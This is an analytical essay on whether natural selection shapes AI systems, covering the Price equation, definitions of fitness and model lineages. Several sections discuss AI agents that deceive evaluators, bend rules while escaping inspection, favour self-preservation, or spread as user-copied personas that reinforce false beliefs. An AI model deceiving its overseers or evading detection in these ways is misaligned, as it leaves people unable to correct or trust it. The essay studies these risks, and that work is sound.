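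Individual traits also change in consistent directions. Parent and child have different licences in about 15 per cent of cases, and most of these changes are from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, the new one most often lacks these terms, which suggests that some developers ignore the original conditions. Derived models also list fewer languages than their parents, with a trend towards English alone, and their model cards are about half as long. The listed task changes in 23 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of those changes fit a single ordering, roughly from basic text and speech processing to more specialised work.

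Laufer and colleagues suggest that these drifts reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. This is plausible, but a drift between parent and child is different from natural selection. It belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes in transmission. Selection for permissive licences would mean that models with such licences leave more descendants, which the figures on drift don't measure.

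The study also examines labels rather than behaviour, and a developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights. The family trees omit undeclared parents, all distillation, and closed models such as those behind ChatGPT. The study therefore shows that published models form long lineages in which related models have strongly similar descriptions, but it doesn't show whether models inherit honesty or deceit.

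### Tangled lineages and wholesale redesign

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection would be weak in AI, partly because lineages are tangled and systems can be redesigned wholesale. In animals, complex adaptations accumulate because each generation keeps nearly everything the last one had. Engineers can discard a design and build a new one from parts of several others. Hendrycks, however, points out that the Price equation requires only some resemblance between a system and its successors.

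The equation can be made to show how much each side is entitled to claim. Suppose that a successor keeps a fraction h of whatever made its source differ from the average, and that redesign shifts all successors by an amount d. Substituting this into the Price equation gives

Δz̄ = h × Cov(w, z)/w̄ + d

For example, z could be the percentage of tests in which an agent deceives its users. Suppose competition would raise the average by 2 points per generation if successors were perfect copies. If they keep only a quarter of their sources' differences from the average, selection raises it by half a point. If a redesign also cuts deception by 5 points, the average falls by 4.5 points.

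In this example, redesign matters far more than selection, which supports Boudry and Friederich. But redesign isn't necessarily beneficial. If companies redesign their agents to copy whatever sold best last year, d will push in the same direction as competition, and faster. So the important question is what the designers are trying to achieve.

To apply the equation, an analyst must also assign each successor to its sources. This is easy with fine-tuning. But if a model has weights from one company, learned its style from a rival's outputs and uses a training method from a published paper, there is no obvious way to divide its ancestry among the three. The analyst can choose a rule, such as counting only weights, but a different rule may give a different answer about which lineage is growing.

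### Evolution with learning and search

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) formally compares evolution with and without inherited learning. In the model, each individual in a population chooses one of two actions in each generation. The environment is then in one of two states, the same for everyone. Individuals whose action suits the state leave m offspring, and the rest leave none.

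Let p be the probability of the first state, and f the share of a lineage that chooses the action suited to it. A lineage that always chooses that action dies out the first time the other state occurs. In the long run a lineage grows fastest if f equals p, so that it divides its bets in proportion to the odds. Any other f slows its growth by

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

which Lo and Zhao call growth regret. It is zero when f equals p and rises roughly with the square of the gap.

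Lo and Zhao next suppose that p changes permanently. A few individuals already behave in a way that suits the new odds, while the rest still follow the old ones. They compare three ways the population could adapt. In their numerical example, p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and one individual in 10,000 already suits the new odds. The last column of the table gives the average number of generations until regret falls to 1 per cent of its initial level.

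| Mechanism | What happens to the unsuited lineage | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It keeps its behaviour and loses ground | 2Δ | 145 |
| Lamarckian | It closes a fraction λ of its gap in each generation, and offspring inherit the progress | −2 log(1 − λ) | 22 |
| Agent-directed | It first tries n variants and keeps the best, then learns as above | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 6.2 |

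Here Δ is the initial growth advantage of the suited lineage, and G is the average gain from searching among variants. The example sets λ at 0.1 and allows one variant per generation. With ten variants, the number of generations falls from 6.2 to 3.9.

Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the suited lineage starts out so rare. If that lineage were absent, the population would never adapt, since the model leaves out mutation. Lamarckian adaptation is faster only if learning is effective enough, which in the example means λ must exceed about 0.078. Below that, it is slower than Darwinian adaptation because learning makes the two lineages more alike, which reduces the differences that selection acts on.

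If AI agents inherit what earlier versions learned, natural selection may contribute little to their long-run improvement, and most of the change will be towards whatever their learning targets. Lo and Zhao find that if the target is wrong, the searching lineage approaches the wrong behaviour, and more variants only get it there sooner. The population can still recover if a well-suited lineage outgrows the misguided one, but recovery is very slow when the error is small.

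Some of the advantage comes from the model's own assumptions. Every variant moves toward the target, and an outside evaluator always identifies the best one. The results are also measured in generations, which may differ greatly in time and cost. More importantly, the model treats the fastest-growing behaviour as the correct one. If Hendrycks is right that this behaviour would harm people, the same equations describe natural selection undoing what a well-meaning evaluator had taught.

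### Personas that users pass on

Personas can help test whether something smaller than a model could evolve. Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for users who said they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot. She found few such cases before 2025 and a surge in April 2025, mostly involving GPT-4o. The personas focused on similar themes, especially spirals, recursion and their own awareness, and many users began posting on their behalf.

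Two of the practices Lopez describes look like reproduction. Users circulated "seeds", short prompts designed to call up a similar character in someone else's chat. They also saved "spores", longer descriptions that let a particular character resume after its chat had ended or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the right sort of character. Some users wrote manifestos, saying they hoped developers would train future models on them. Lopez concludes that in these cases the persona is the agent and the model is more like the material it lives in. She calls most of the personas parasitic because they reinforce their users' false beliefs, but thinks the pattern most likely arose largely without deliberate planning by an AI.

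This is weak evidence of evolution. Lopez collected the cases by hand, with no systematic count and no comparison with personas that failed to spread. Nobody has measured how closely a persona made from a seed resembles its source, or whether some seeds leave more successors because of their content. Lopez also reports that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases. If so, the characters resemble one another largely because the same model produced them, not because one descended from another. The decline she observed after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o fits that explanation.

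A commenter on Lopez's post raised a different objection, that people who believe they have met a conscious being in distress have an ordinary reason to publicise it. The commenter argued that ignoring their beliefs explains as little as describing Christianity as a text that infects its readers. Another commenter replied that it is useful to study how such ideas spread without first settling whether they are true. Both can be right, since people might copy a persona because it claims to be conscious. Testing this would require a prediction, and a follow-up post, *Persona Parasitology*, discusses what the comparison with parasites would predict, while acknowledging important differences. So far, seeds and spores show that users can copy a persona separately from a model, but not that selection has shaped any persona over successive copies.

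### A human and an AI as one unit

The unit of selection could also be larger than an AI system. The cells of animals and plants descend from a merger of two microbes, one of which became the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. The partners once reproduced separately and now reproduce together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) argues that people and AI could undergo a similar change. Children already inherit their parents' genes. If society also required everyone to carry an AI device, and gave each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, human–AI pairs would vary, have offspring that resembled them, and differ in reproductive success.

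Rainey's argument relies on what he calls ecological scaffolding, in which outside conditions make a group reproduce as a unit before it has evolved any means of doing so. He reports an experiment with 60 small communities of bacteria, each a mixture of red and green cells that together looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded half the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over in every community after 35 rounds. The mixture persisted when they kept the yellowest communities instead. Selection among communities had overcome selection among cells, even though the communities depended entirely on the experimenters to reproduce.

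Rainey also warns in his 2026 paper that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that people would be the controlling partner in a human–AI pair. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under its partner's control. Rainey describes the whole analysis as speculative. Parents do pass on devices and accounts, but a child who received a parent's AI assistant today would probably replace it many times before having children. Heredity in the AI half of the pair would therefore be very weak unless some institution enforced it.

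Businesses might avoid that obstacle. Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that firms vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system, recruit new staff around it and create a second firm much like the first. Market competition would then select among combinations of people and software that had descendants, and a new generation could begin as soon as someone funded another branch.

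## How would the fitness of an AI agent be defined and measured?

Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and opponents of Darwin's theory have long complained that the phrase is empty. If "the fittest" just means the organisms that survive and reproduce, the phrase means only that the survivors survive, which no observation could refute. Biologists have often encouraged this complaint by defining fitness that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives the example of C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes [eggs and sperm] to the next generation".

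The same problem arises for AI. Suppose a researcher finds that a deceptive agent has more copies than an honest one and concludes that the deceptive agent is fitter. If fitness is only the number of copies, this conclusion just restates the finding. It doesn't explain the difference or give any reason to expect it to continue. To explain anything, fitness has to be a property the agent has independently of how many copies it ends up with.

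### Fitness as a propensity

One option is to define fitness as a good match between an organism and its surroundings. In a version that follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, one organism is fitter than another if its traits do more to solve the "design problems" that its environment poses. This is close to the ordinary meaning of the word, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can list all the problems an environment poses, and the obvious way to weigh them is by their effect on the number of offspring, which makes the definition circular again.

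Most philosophers of biology have preferred the propensity interpretation, which Robert Brandon proposed in 1978 and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979. A propensity is a tendency that a thing can have without ever showing it, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. An animal may likewise be well equipped to raise many young but be killed by lightning before it has any. On this view, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it will probably leave more offspring there. The fitter organism sometimes leaves fewer, so the claim that fitter organisms leave more offspring is no longer true by definition.

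It is hard to say exactly which tendency counts as fitness. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may lose them all, while a neighbour with a smaller brood raises every one. Irregular reproduction also slows a line's growth. In Brandon's example, one organism leaves two offspring every year, and another alternates between three and one. Both average two, but if the second starts with three, after nine years the regular line has grown to 512 and the irregular line to 243. Brandon therefore defined fitness as the expected number of offspring minus a correction that depends on the variation and on the environment. He left the form of the correction unspecified because biologists can determine it only after studying the particular case.

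Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey tried in 2013 to do without the blank. They consider every possible future for an individual's descendants, weight each by its probability, and define fitness as the long-run growth factor:

F = exp( lim (1/t) Σ Pr(ω) ln φ(ω, t) )

Here ω is one possible future, Pr(ω) is its probability, φ(ω, t) is the number of descendants at time t in that future, and the limit is taken as t goes to infinity. (Pence and Ramsey use an integral instead of a sum.) Under this definition, an organism that always leaves one offspring is fitter than one with an even chance of leaving none or two, because the second organism's line will almost certainly die out eventually. The definition handles the known counterexamples, but it is undefined for populations that fluctuate too wildly, and nobody can observe an endless future.

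The distinction between immediate and long-run success matters especially for AI systems that design their own successors, because a successor may be very unlike its designer. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, represents such systems as a branching tree of programs. Each program proposes new programs, and people decide how much computing power to give them. That allocation is the program's fitness. The long-run success of a lineage depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, found by multiplying the lineage's average fitness in each generation and taking the appropriate root:

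g = lim (f̄₀ × f̄₁ × … × f̄ₛ₋₁)^(1/s)

Suppose one program has a fitness of 4, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The first lineage is twice as large after one generation, the two are equal after two, and the second is twice as large after three. Harris proves that a lineage's share of the population shrinks towards zero if its exponent is lower than that of the whole population, however well the lineage starts.

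Harris also shows that average fitness need not rise in this model and can even fall towards zero. It does climb to the highest value that any reachable program has or approaches if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. The best-selling agent today is therefore a poor guide to the future population if nobody knows what sort of successors it would design. However, Harris's programs don't communicate and can't adjust their designs after watching people or other programs, so real systems could behave differently.

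### Counting persistence instead of offspring

The offspring of some living things are hard to count. An aspen grove can consist of thousands of trunks growing from one root system, and it is unclear whether a new trunk counts as a birth or just growth. Bouchard (2008), in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, drew on clonal plants, colonies and ecosystems to argue that biologists should compare how long lineages last. On this view, one lineage is fitter than another if it is more likely to persist for some stated length of time. Having many offspring is a very good way to persist, but not the only way.

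The biologist Leigh Van Valen had earlier proposed a different measure, control of energy, by which a community becomes fitter when it expands its share of the available energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this measure can miss improvements in efficiency. A plant that comes to need only half as much light is surely better off, but it controls no more energy than before.

Persistence is a suitable measure of fitness for an AI service that its owner updates in place for years and never copies. But the choice of measure affects which claims need evidence. Hendrycks claims that self-preservation increases fitness by definition. This is nearly right if fitness means persistence, though an AI can try to preserve itself and fail. If fitness means the number of copies, the claim that self-preservation increases it needs evidence.

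### Hendrycks's definitions

Hendrycks defines fitness as "the degree of propagation of an AI system", which could mean downloads, customers or imitators, among other things. His appendix is more precise. Following Godfrey-Smith, he requires that a trait covary with the "quantity of information left by individuals" and be part of the cause. Elsewhere in the appendix, he describes AI agents as improving their fitness to use more free energy or to have their information "occupy more space-time volume".

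The quantity of information is hard to measure in a way that suits the argument. The simplest method is to count bytes. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and 35 gigabytes if the weights are rounded to 4 bits. The smaller file runs on cheaper machines and may therefore spread further, but each copy counts for only a quarter as much. A huge model that nobody wants could also count as fitter than a small popular one. An analyst could instead count only distinct information, since a second copy of a file contains nothing new. But a million copies would then count the same as one, so the measure would ignore the spreading that worries Hendrycks. It is harder still to measure how much of a teacher model's information survives in a student that learned only from its outputs.

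Space-time volume usefully combines the number of copies with how long they last, so ten copies lasting a year equal one copy lasting ten years. But it counts an unused file in storage as much as a file that is running a bank. Free energy is close to Van Valen's proposal and shares its defect, because a wasteful model that needs twice the electricity for the same work would look twice as fit.

These definitions could make Hendrycks's thesis empty, depending on what he means by selfishness. If a selfish system is only one that tends to spread its own information, the thesis is just that systems which tend to spread themselves tend to spread, which is the same circularity critics found in Spencer's "survival of the fittest". The thesis gains content from the further claim that these systems spread in ways that harm people. Testing that claim would require measuring the harm separately, for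 example by recording how often each agent lies or breaks the law, and then seeing which agents spread.

The causal requirement also helps. If a phone company makes an assistant the default on every handset, and the assistant happens to flatter its users, flattery will be correlated with wide use, but it will have no selective advantage in Hendrycks's precise sense unless it helped cause that use. His definition in the appendix is therefore much better than the short one, provided that someone decides what to count.

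### Comparing measures on three invented models

Three invented models, with made-up figures, show how much that decision matters. Alder is an open model that anyone can download. Birch is a closed model that its owner runs as a paid service. Cedar was an earlier service that its owner withdrew after many developers had trained new models on text it produced.

| Measure | Alder (open) | Birch (closed) | Cedar (withdrawn) |
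|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 3 |
| Instances running now | 30,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Monthly users | 5 million | 200 million | 0 |
| Revenue in the past year | $10 million | $6 billion | $0 |
| Models fine-tuned from its weights | 9,000 | 20 | 60 |
| Models trained on its outputs | 400 | 1,500 | 8,000 |
| Months in service | 18 so far | 12 so far | 30 |

Each model comes first on at least one measure, and the three models rank in five different orders across the seven rows. No fact about evolution determines which order is right. An analyst could combine the rows into one score, but would have to decide, for example, how many downloads count as much as one fine-tuned descendant.

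The choice also affects how common a trait appears to be. Suppose Alder bends rules and the other two don't. Rule-benders then make up 99.9 per cent of the population if we count copies of weights, but less than 6 per cent if we count running instances. The count of instances usually matters more for assessing harm, because a copy that nobody runs can't do anything.

Downloads overstate the number of copies in use, since people download models out of curiosity and automated software may fetch the same file repeatedly. Harris's measure, computing power, can be more informative because it tracks what people are willing to pay to run, but it rewards inefficiency, as Van Valen's does. Time in service is misleading while a model is still in use. Birch's 12 months cannot be fairly compared with Cedar's 30, because Cedar has been retired and Birch may yet last for ten years.

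Users and revenue are better treated as possible causes of propagation than as forms of it, because a model with high revenue leaves no successors if its owner spends the money on something else. Keeping them separate also avoids the circularity that critics saw in Spencer's "survival of the fittest". The claim that models with more revenue in one year have more descendants three years later could then be tested and found false.

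Descendants are the closest equivalent to offspring, but an analyst still has to choose whether to count children or later generations. In the IBM family tree that Laufer and colleagues studied, most of the descendants came through two of the original model's children. Models trained on another model's outputs are harder to count, because their developers often don't say where the training text came from. Cedar has its greatest influence through such models, so an analyst who relied on public records could conclude that it had almost no effect, even if its habits were common throughout the industry.

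### Do archived weights count as survival?

Most withdrawn models still exist, though Cedar's low numbers might suggest otherwise. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic (2025) promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a low-cost step. Keeping models available to the public is much more expensive, since the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer. On its documentation page *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says that it retires old models to free capacity for new releases and that it hopes to make past models publicly available again some day.

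An archived model survives if fitness means persistence, but has zero fitness if fitness is measured by users or running instances. The propensity interpretation is more useful because it accounts for what might still happen. A seed buried in dry soil has some chance of growing later, and biologists can include that chance in the parent plant's expected number of offspring. Similarly, if an archived model has a 2 per cent chance of release and would likely have 50 descendants if released, its expected number of descendants is one. That number depends almost entirely on the intentions of the model's owner, which outsiders can only guess.

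Anthropic's promise covers every publicly released model, whatever its traits. While the company lasts, all these models have the same chance of remaining in storage, so in the Price equation the covariance between any trait and this kind of survival is zero. Archiving on these terms therefore preserves variation without selecting among released models. Storing only the models that had pleaded to be kept would instead select for that behavior.

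Continued public access is more selective. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its Claude website and, on request, to developers. It said it chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved its distinctive character, and it made no commitment to do the same for every model. In this case a model's traits plausibly helped it stay in use, although one case is little evidence of how often this happens. Because Opus 3 still answers questions, an analyst who counted retirements as deaths would misclassify it.

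### The Price equation with 100 agents

Once an analyst has chosen what to count, the Price equation shows how selection and retraining combine. Suppose there are 100 agents, half of which bend rules when it suits their task. Let z be 1 for a rule-bender and 0 for any other agent, so the average of z is the share of rule-benders, initially 0.50. Businesses find the rule-benders more productive, so on average they make 1.5 copies of each rule-bender and 1.0 of each other agent. The copies then replace the originals.

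Mean fitness is (50 × 1.5 + 50 × 1.0)/100, or 1.25. The covariance of fitness and rule-bending is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages:

Cov(w, z) = 0.75 − (1.25 × 0.50) = 0.125

Dividing by mean fitness gives 0.125/1.25 = 0.10. If every copy behaves like its source, the second term of the equation is zero and the share of rule-benders rises from 0.50 to 0.60. A direct count gives the same share, with 75 rule-benders among the 125 agents in the new generation.

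Now suppose that developers retrain 40 per cent of the rule-benders' copies to obey the rules. Selection still contributes +0.10, because businesses made the same number of copies as before. But a rule-bender's copies now have an average z of 0.6 where their source had 1, a change of −0.4. The second term of the equation becomes

E(w Δz)/w̄ = (0.5 × 1.5 × −0.4)/1.25 = −0.24

The total change is 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14, so the share of rule-benders falls to 0.36. A direct count gives the same share, because developers converted 30 of the 75 rule-bending copies and left 45 rule-benders among 125 agents. Rule-bending became less common even though businesses favoured it throughout.

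To break even, developers have to leave 62.5 rule-benders among the 125 agents. That means converting 12.5 of the 75 copies, or one in six. This figure applies only when rule-benders are half the population. Let p be their share and r the fraction of their copies that developers retrain. If the copying rates stay the same, the share in the next generation is

p′ = 1.5 (1 − r) p / (1 + 0.5p)

The share stops changing when p = 1 − 3r. If developers retrain one copy in ten, rule-benders settle at 70 per cent of the population, and if they retrain one in six, rule-benders settle at 50 per cent. To eliminate rule-bending, developers must retrain at least one copy in three. They need the higher rate because rule-benders have a larger advantage when they are rare. Rare rule-benders compete almost entirely with ordinary agents and have a 50 per cent advantage over the average, which falls to 20 per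 cent when they make up half the population.

Hendrycks's own conditions for evolution allow for this. The version in his appendix requires that variation can be retained "without developmental bias", and systematic retraining is such a bias.

### When developers cannot see the trait

Developers can retrain the right copies only if they can tell which agents bend rules. If they can't, the second term is zero again, and the share of rule-benders rises from 0.50 to 0.60, then to 0.69, and reaches 0.88 after five rounds. Identifying only some of the rule-benders still slows the rise. If retraining works on half the agents that undergo it, developers have to identify one rule-bender in three to keep the share at 0.50.

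A mixture of visible and hidden rule-benders is more misleading. Suppose developers can recognise 40 of the 50 rule-benders and successfully retrain all the copies of those 40. The other 10 leave 15 copies, so the share of rule-benders falls from 50 to 12 per cent, and inspections find none. But selection still favours the hidden rule-benders, which leave 1.5 copies each. After five more rounds they make up 51 per cent of the population, and inspections still find none.

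Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated a similar process. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers attached. One is its effect on the model's score in a test of good behaviour, and the other is its real effect on the world. The simulation makes more copies of models with better scores and ignores the real effects. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. If the two numbers follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

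1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

That is 25 per cent when the test is uncorrelated with real effects, about 10 per cent when the correlation is 0.8, and zero when it is perfect. In the simplest simulation, with a correlation of zero, deceptive beliefs ended up averaging 35 per cent of the total. Stricter selection had little effect on the final outcome, but the population reached it faster.

In a later version, beliefs came in three clusters, one of them mostly deceptive. When that cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, the final share of deceptive ones averaged 32 per cent. The increase is smaller than it looks from these figures, because the other clusters also contained some deceptive beliefs from the start. Eicher found that deception fell significantly without a loss in test scores only in simulations that combined mutation, changing tests and improving evaluators.

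The simulations involved no actual AI models. Because they copied simulated models according to their scores, it follows almost directly that whatever raised the scores would spread. The useful lesson is that applying a poor test more strictly doesn't improve the test. A developer that releases only the top 1 per cent of its models, instead of the top 10 per cent, is still choosing them by the same flawed score.

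### Fitness that people set and fitness that emerges

Eicher's test is an example of a fitness function, a rule that scores each variant and determines how many copies that variant leaves. Eicher wrote the rule in advance and knows exactly what it rewards. Developers do something similar when they choose between candidate models by their results on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, or train a model to earn a numerical reward.

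Biologists estimate fitness in the wild by observation, since nobody specifies it in advance. They watch finches to learn how many offspring those with deep beaks have, and the answer may surprise them. Much of the fitness of commercial AI agents is similar, even though people make every choice. One customer wants a low price, another wants speed, and a third renews a contract out of habit. Together, their choices produce a pattern of copying that none of them intended and that an analyst can discover only afterwards.

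*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) equates a model's fitness with its performance on a range of benchmarks, and reproduction with fine-tuning, distillation and the training of new generations. This is a legitimate assumption in a theoretical model, but in the industry the highest scorer may be expensive or closed and leave few descendants, while developers build thousands of variants from a cheaper model with mediocre scores. A benchmark score measures fitness only to the extent that people copy models because of it. Researchers could check this by comparing scores with family trees like those that Laufer and colleagues assembled.

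Harris's model allows for both kinds of fitness. People could allocate computing power according to how well programs do a well-defined job, or according to their own impressions of the programs. He shows that if deceiving human evaluators increases a program's fitness beyond what its real ability would produce, selection will favour deception as well as ability. He tentatively recommends objective criteria for this reason. Those criteria would reduce the benefit of deceiving evaluators, but they wouldn't make performance on the chosen task a good measure of human welfare. Harris also finds that if fitness and human benefit are only correlated, and there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, catastrophe remains possible even when fitness reaches its maximum.

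Lo and Zhao's model also contains both kinds, an evaluator's scores and the number of offspring that the environment allows. If the evaluator has the wrong target, the scores can keep improving while the lineage grows more slowly than it could.

### Fitness in which environment?

A variant has fitness only relative to an environment. In the test-tube experiments that Lewontin described, two equally fit RNA strands became unequally fit when the experimenters changed the mixture. In Lo and Zhao's numerical example, when the odds change from 40 to 60 per cent, a lineage suited to the old odds grows about 8 per cent less per generation than one suited to the new odds, even though its behaviour has not changed.

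The figure of 1.5 copies in the example of the 100 agents likewise applies only to a particular set of customers and laws. Suppose that rule-benders leave 1.5 copies in businesses that nobody audits but only 0.5 in businesses where auditors catch them, while other agents leave 1.0 everywhere. If a fraction *a* of businesses are audited, rule-benders leave an average of 1.5 − *a* copies. They spread faster than the others if fewer than half of businesses are audited, and more slowly if more than half are. A regulator could therefore reverse the direction of selection by changing how many businesses are audited, even if the agents stayed the same.

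Other agents are part of the environment too. The first agent to send fake invoices might make a lot of money, but the thousandth would face accountants who check every invoice. An agent's fitness would then depend on how common agents like it had become, so a measurement from one year would be a poor guide to the next. Philosophers disagree about where the relevant environment ends even for animals. For an AI agent, choosing one company, one national market or the whole world as the environment could easily change its measured fitness.

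### Testing whether selection favours a trait

The claim "selection favours deceptive agents" is too vague to test. Researchers would have to specify the population, the environment, what counts as deception and how to detect it, what counts as a successor, and how long to wait before counting successors. They would also have to specify a rival variant, because a trait can only be favoured over an alternative. Finally, they would have to say whether the claim is about selection alone or the total change including retraining, since these can have opposite signs.

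A testable version of Hendrycks's argument might be that, among agents that handle insurance claims for American companies, those that mislead customers more often in concealed tests will have more running descendants two years later than equally capable agents at the same price. If the more honest agents had more descendants, that would be evidence against his argument in that market, though it would show little about agents that trade shares or run power stations.

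Even a clear result could be due to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two groups that are expected, from past counts, to leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but that leave equal numbers in the next generation. The mismatch may be due to chance, which biologists call drift, or the original estimate may have been wrong. Earlier counts can't settle the question, because chance may have affected them too. Deciding between the two explanations requires independent evidence of how the trait helps or harms its bearers. For a deceptive claims agent, that evidence might be a record of customers accepting less money than they were owed, followed by the insurer's decision to buy more copies.

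Drift is a serious problem among the largest AI models, because only a few companies train them and a single lawsuit or change of management can end a lineage. But researchers who study agents have a great advantage over biologists, because they can make thousands of identical copies of an agent, change one trait in half of them, and assign the two versions to customers at random. If customers then keep and copy one version more often, price, advertising and the maker's reputation can't explain the difference, because they are the same for both versions.

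## Is the selection of AI systems more like breeding than like wild evolution?

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control which of them reproduce. Dairy cattle meet this criterion because farmers decide which bull fathers each calf. House cats are a doubtful case because most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich apply the criterion to AI systems and conclude that they are still domesticated. If so, farm animals and pets may be a better guide than wild animals to how AI agents will turn out.

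### The domestication argument

People decide which AI systems to develop, approve, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Some developers use genetic algorithms, programs that generate variants of a solution, keep the best ones and vary those again. But the developers set up the search, decide what counts as best and can stop it at any time.

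People use foresight at two points in this process. Engineers choose which variants to try, and an aircraft designer who knows some physics won't test most possible changes to a wing. Harris also contrasts this with biology, where mutations are random, and calls the design of AI descendants "strongly directed". People then choose which variants to keep, and Boudry and Friederich consider this second choice more important. Some crop breeders, for example, irradiate plants to cause random mutations. They cannot predict the results, but they still decide which plants to grow next year.

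Developers will presumably try to weed out systems that deceive or try to dominate them. All else being equal, those traits would then reduce a system's fitness. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expected systems that serve people even slightly better to multiply from one generation to the next.

They mainly object that Hendrycks moves from the broad sense of "natural selection" to blind selection. The broad sense is respectable, and *The causes of COVID-19* quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon as calling artificial selection "just one type of natural selection". But the generalisation that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures is based on evolution in the wild. A drive to stay alive and gather resources will help a wild animal leave more offspring in almost any circumstances, but it will help a dog do so only if breeders like the results.

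This objection succeeds against the general argument, but it doesn't show that AI agents will be docile, which depends on what the people who control their reproduction want. It also doesn't affect Hendrycks's argument about side-constraints, because that argument doesn't rely on a comparison with wild animals.

### Domesticated animals can be dangerous

Boudry and Friederich warn that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs for aggression, and breeds such as the American Bully XL can be dangerous even to their owners. An army that kept only its deadliest AI systems would also be domesticating them, because it would control which ones were copied.

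Breeders can also produce something harmful by accident. New varieties of potato have often turned out poisonous because a dormant gene became active again. AI developers face a similar risk because they can observe what a model does but understand little about how it does it. Boudry and Friederich describe this limited understanding as a return to an earlier stage of engineering, and they accept that it makes AI harder to control than aircraft or reactors. They deny that it makes selection blind, since a breeder can see which dogs bite without knowing anything about genes.

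Boudry and Friederich also consider AI systems that design their own successors. These systems would no longer be domesticated, but selection among them would not be blind either, because they would choose their successors by their own criteria. Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligent system would submit to a "bumbling process" of unguided evolution. This is plausible if one system plans the future of a single lineage, but less so if many such systems compete. Foresight within each lineage doesn't give any of them control over which lineage wins, just as many companies go bankrupt despite planning carefully.

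More tentatively, they suggest that blind selection is declining everywhere. People and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals, and people increasingly manage the evolution of other species. However, farms that breed cattle have also unintentionally produced antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Greater control over one population can create new opportunities for blind selection in another.

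### Breeders who have competitors

Hendrycks anticipates the comparison with breeding in an appendix to his 2023 paper. He sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection, partly because it has little theoretical importance in biology and partly because, in practice, selectors under competition choose whatever keeps them competitive. He expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents available, and writes that these "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) says that natural selection makes some misalignment inevitable, meaning that some AI systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend.

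A breeder of racing greyhounds is under similar pressure. He may care more about a dog's temper than its speed, but if only fast dogs win prize money, breeders like him will go out of business and the breed will get faster. This is artificial selection, but calling it that doesn't help predict the result, which depends on the rules of the race. Hendrycks is right that people's values may not prevail even when people do the choosing.

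Breeding greyhounds for racing makes them vicious only if vicious dogs run faster. Likewise, competition favours unscrupulous AI agents only if they gain more from cheating than they lose through distrust. In reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich doubt that a selfish system would do better under the pressures developers face, which include profit, customer satisfaction, regulation and safety rules. They add that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets, though both had strict regulators.

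### Many breeders

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They therefore accept the distinction that Boudry and Friederich drew, but they think the comparison with domestic animals gives false reassurance. Boudry quotes and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

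Their first objection is that Boudry and Friederich assume that selection is centrally controlled. Anyone can cheaply copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. The three researchers think this looks more like ecology than animal breeding.

Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the often unconscious decisions of thousands of people, with no central programme. He adds that people's varied tastes make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type, just as dog breeds have developed in many directions.

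Having many selectors doesn't make selection blind. Their variety is only partly reassuring, though, because the harm may come from a few unusual systems. If a hundred people each breed dogs to their own taste, the dogs won't all be vicious, but somebody will probably breed a vicious one. A dangerous AI model could also spread much faster than a dangerous breed of dog, since people could copy it thousands of times in a day.

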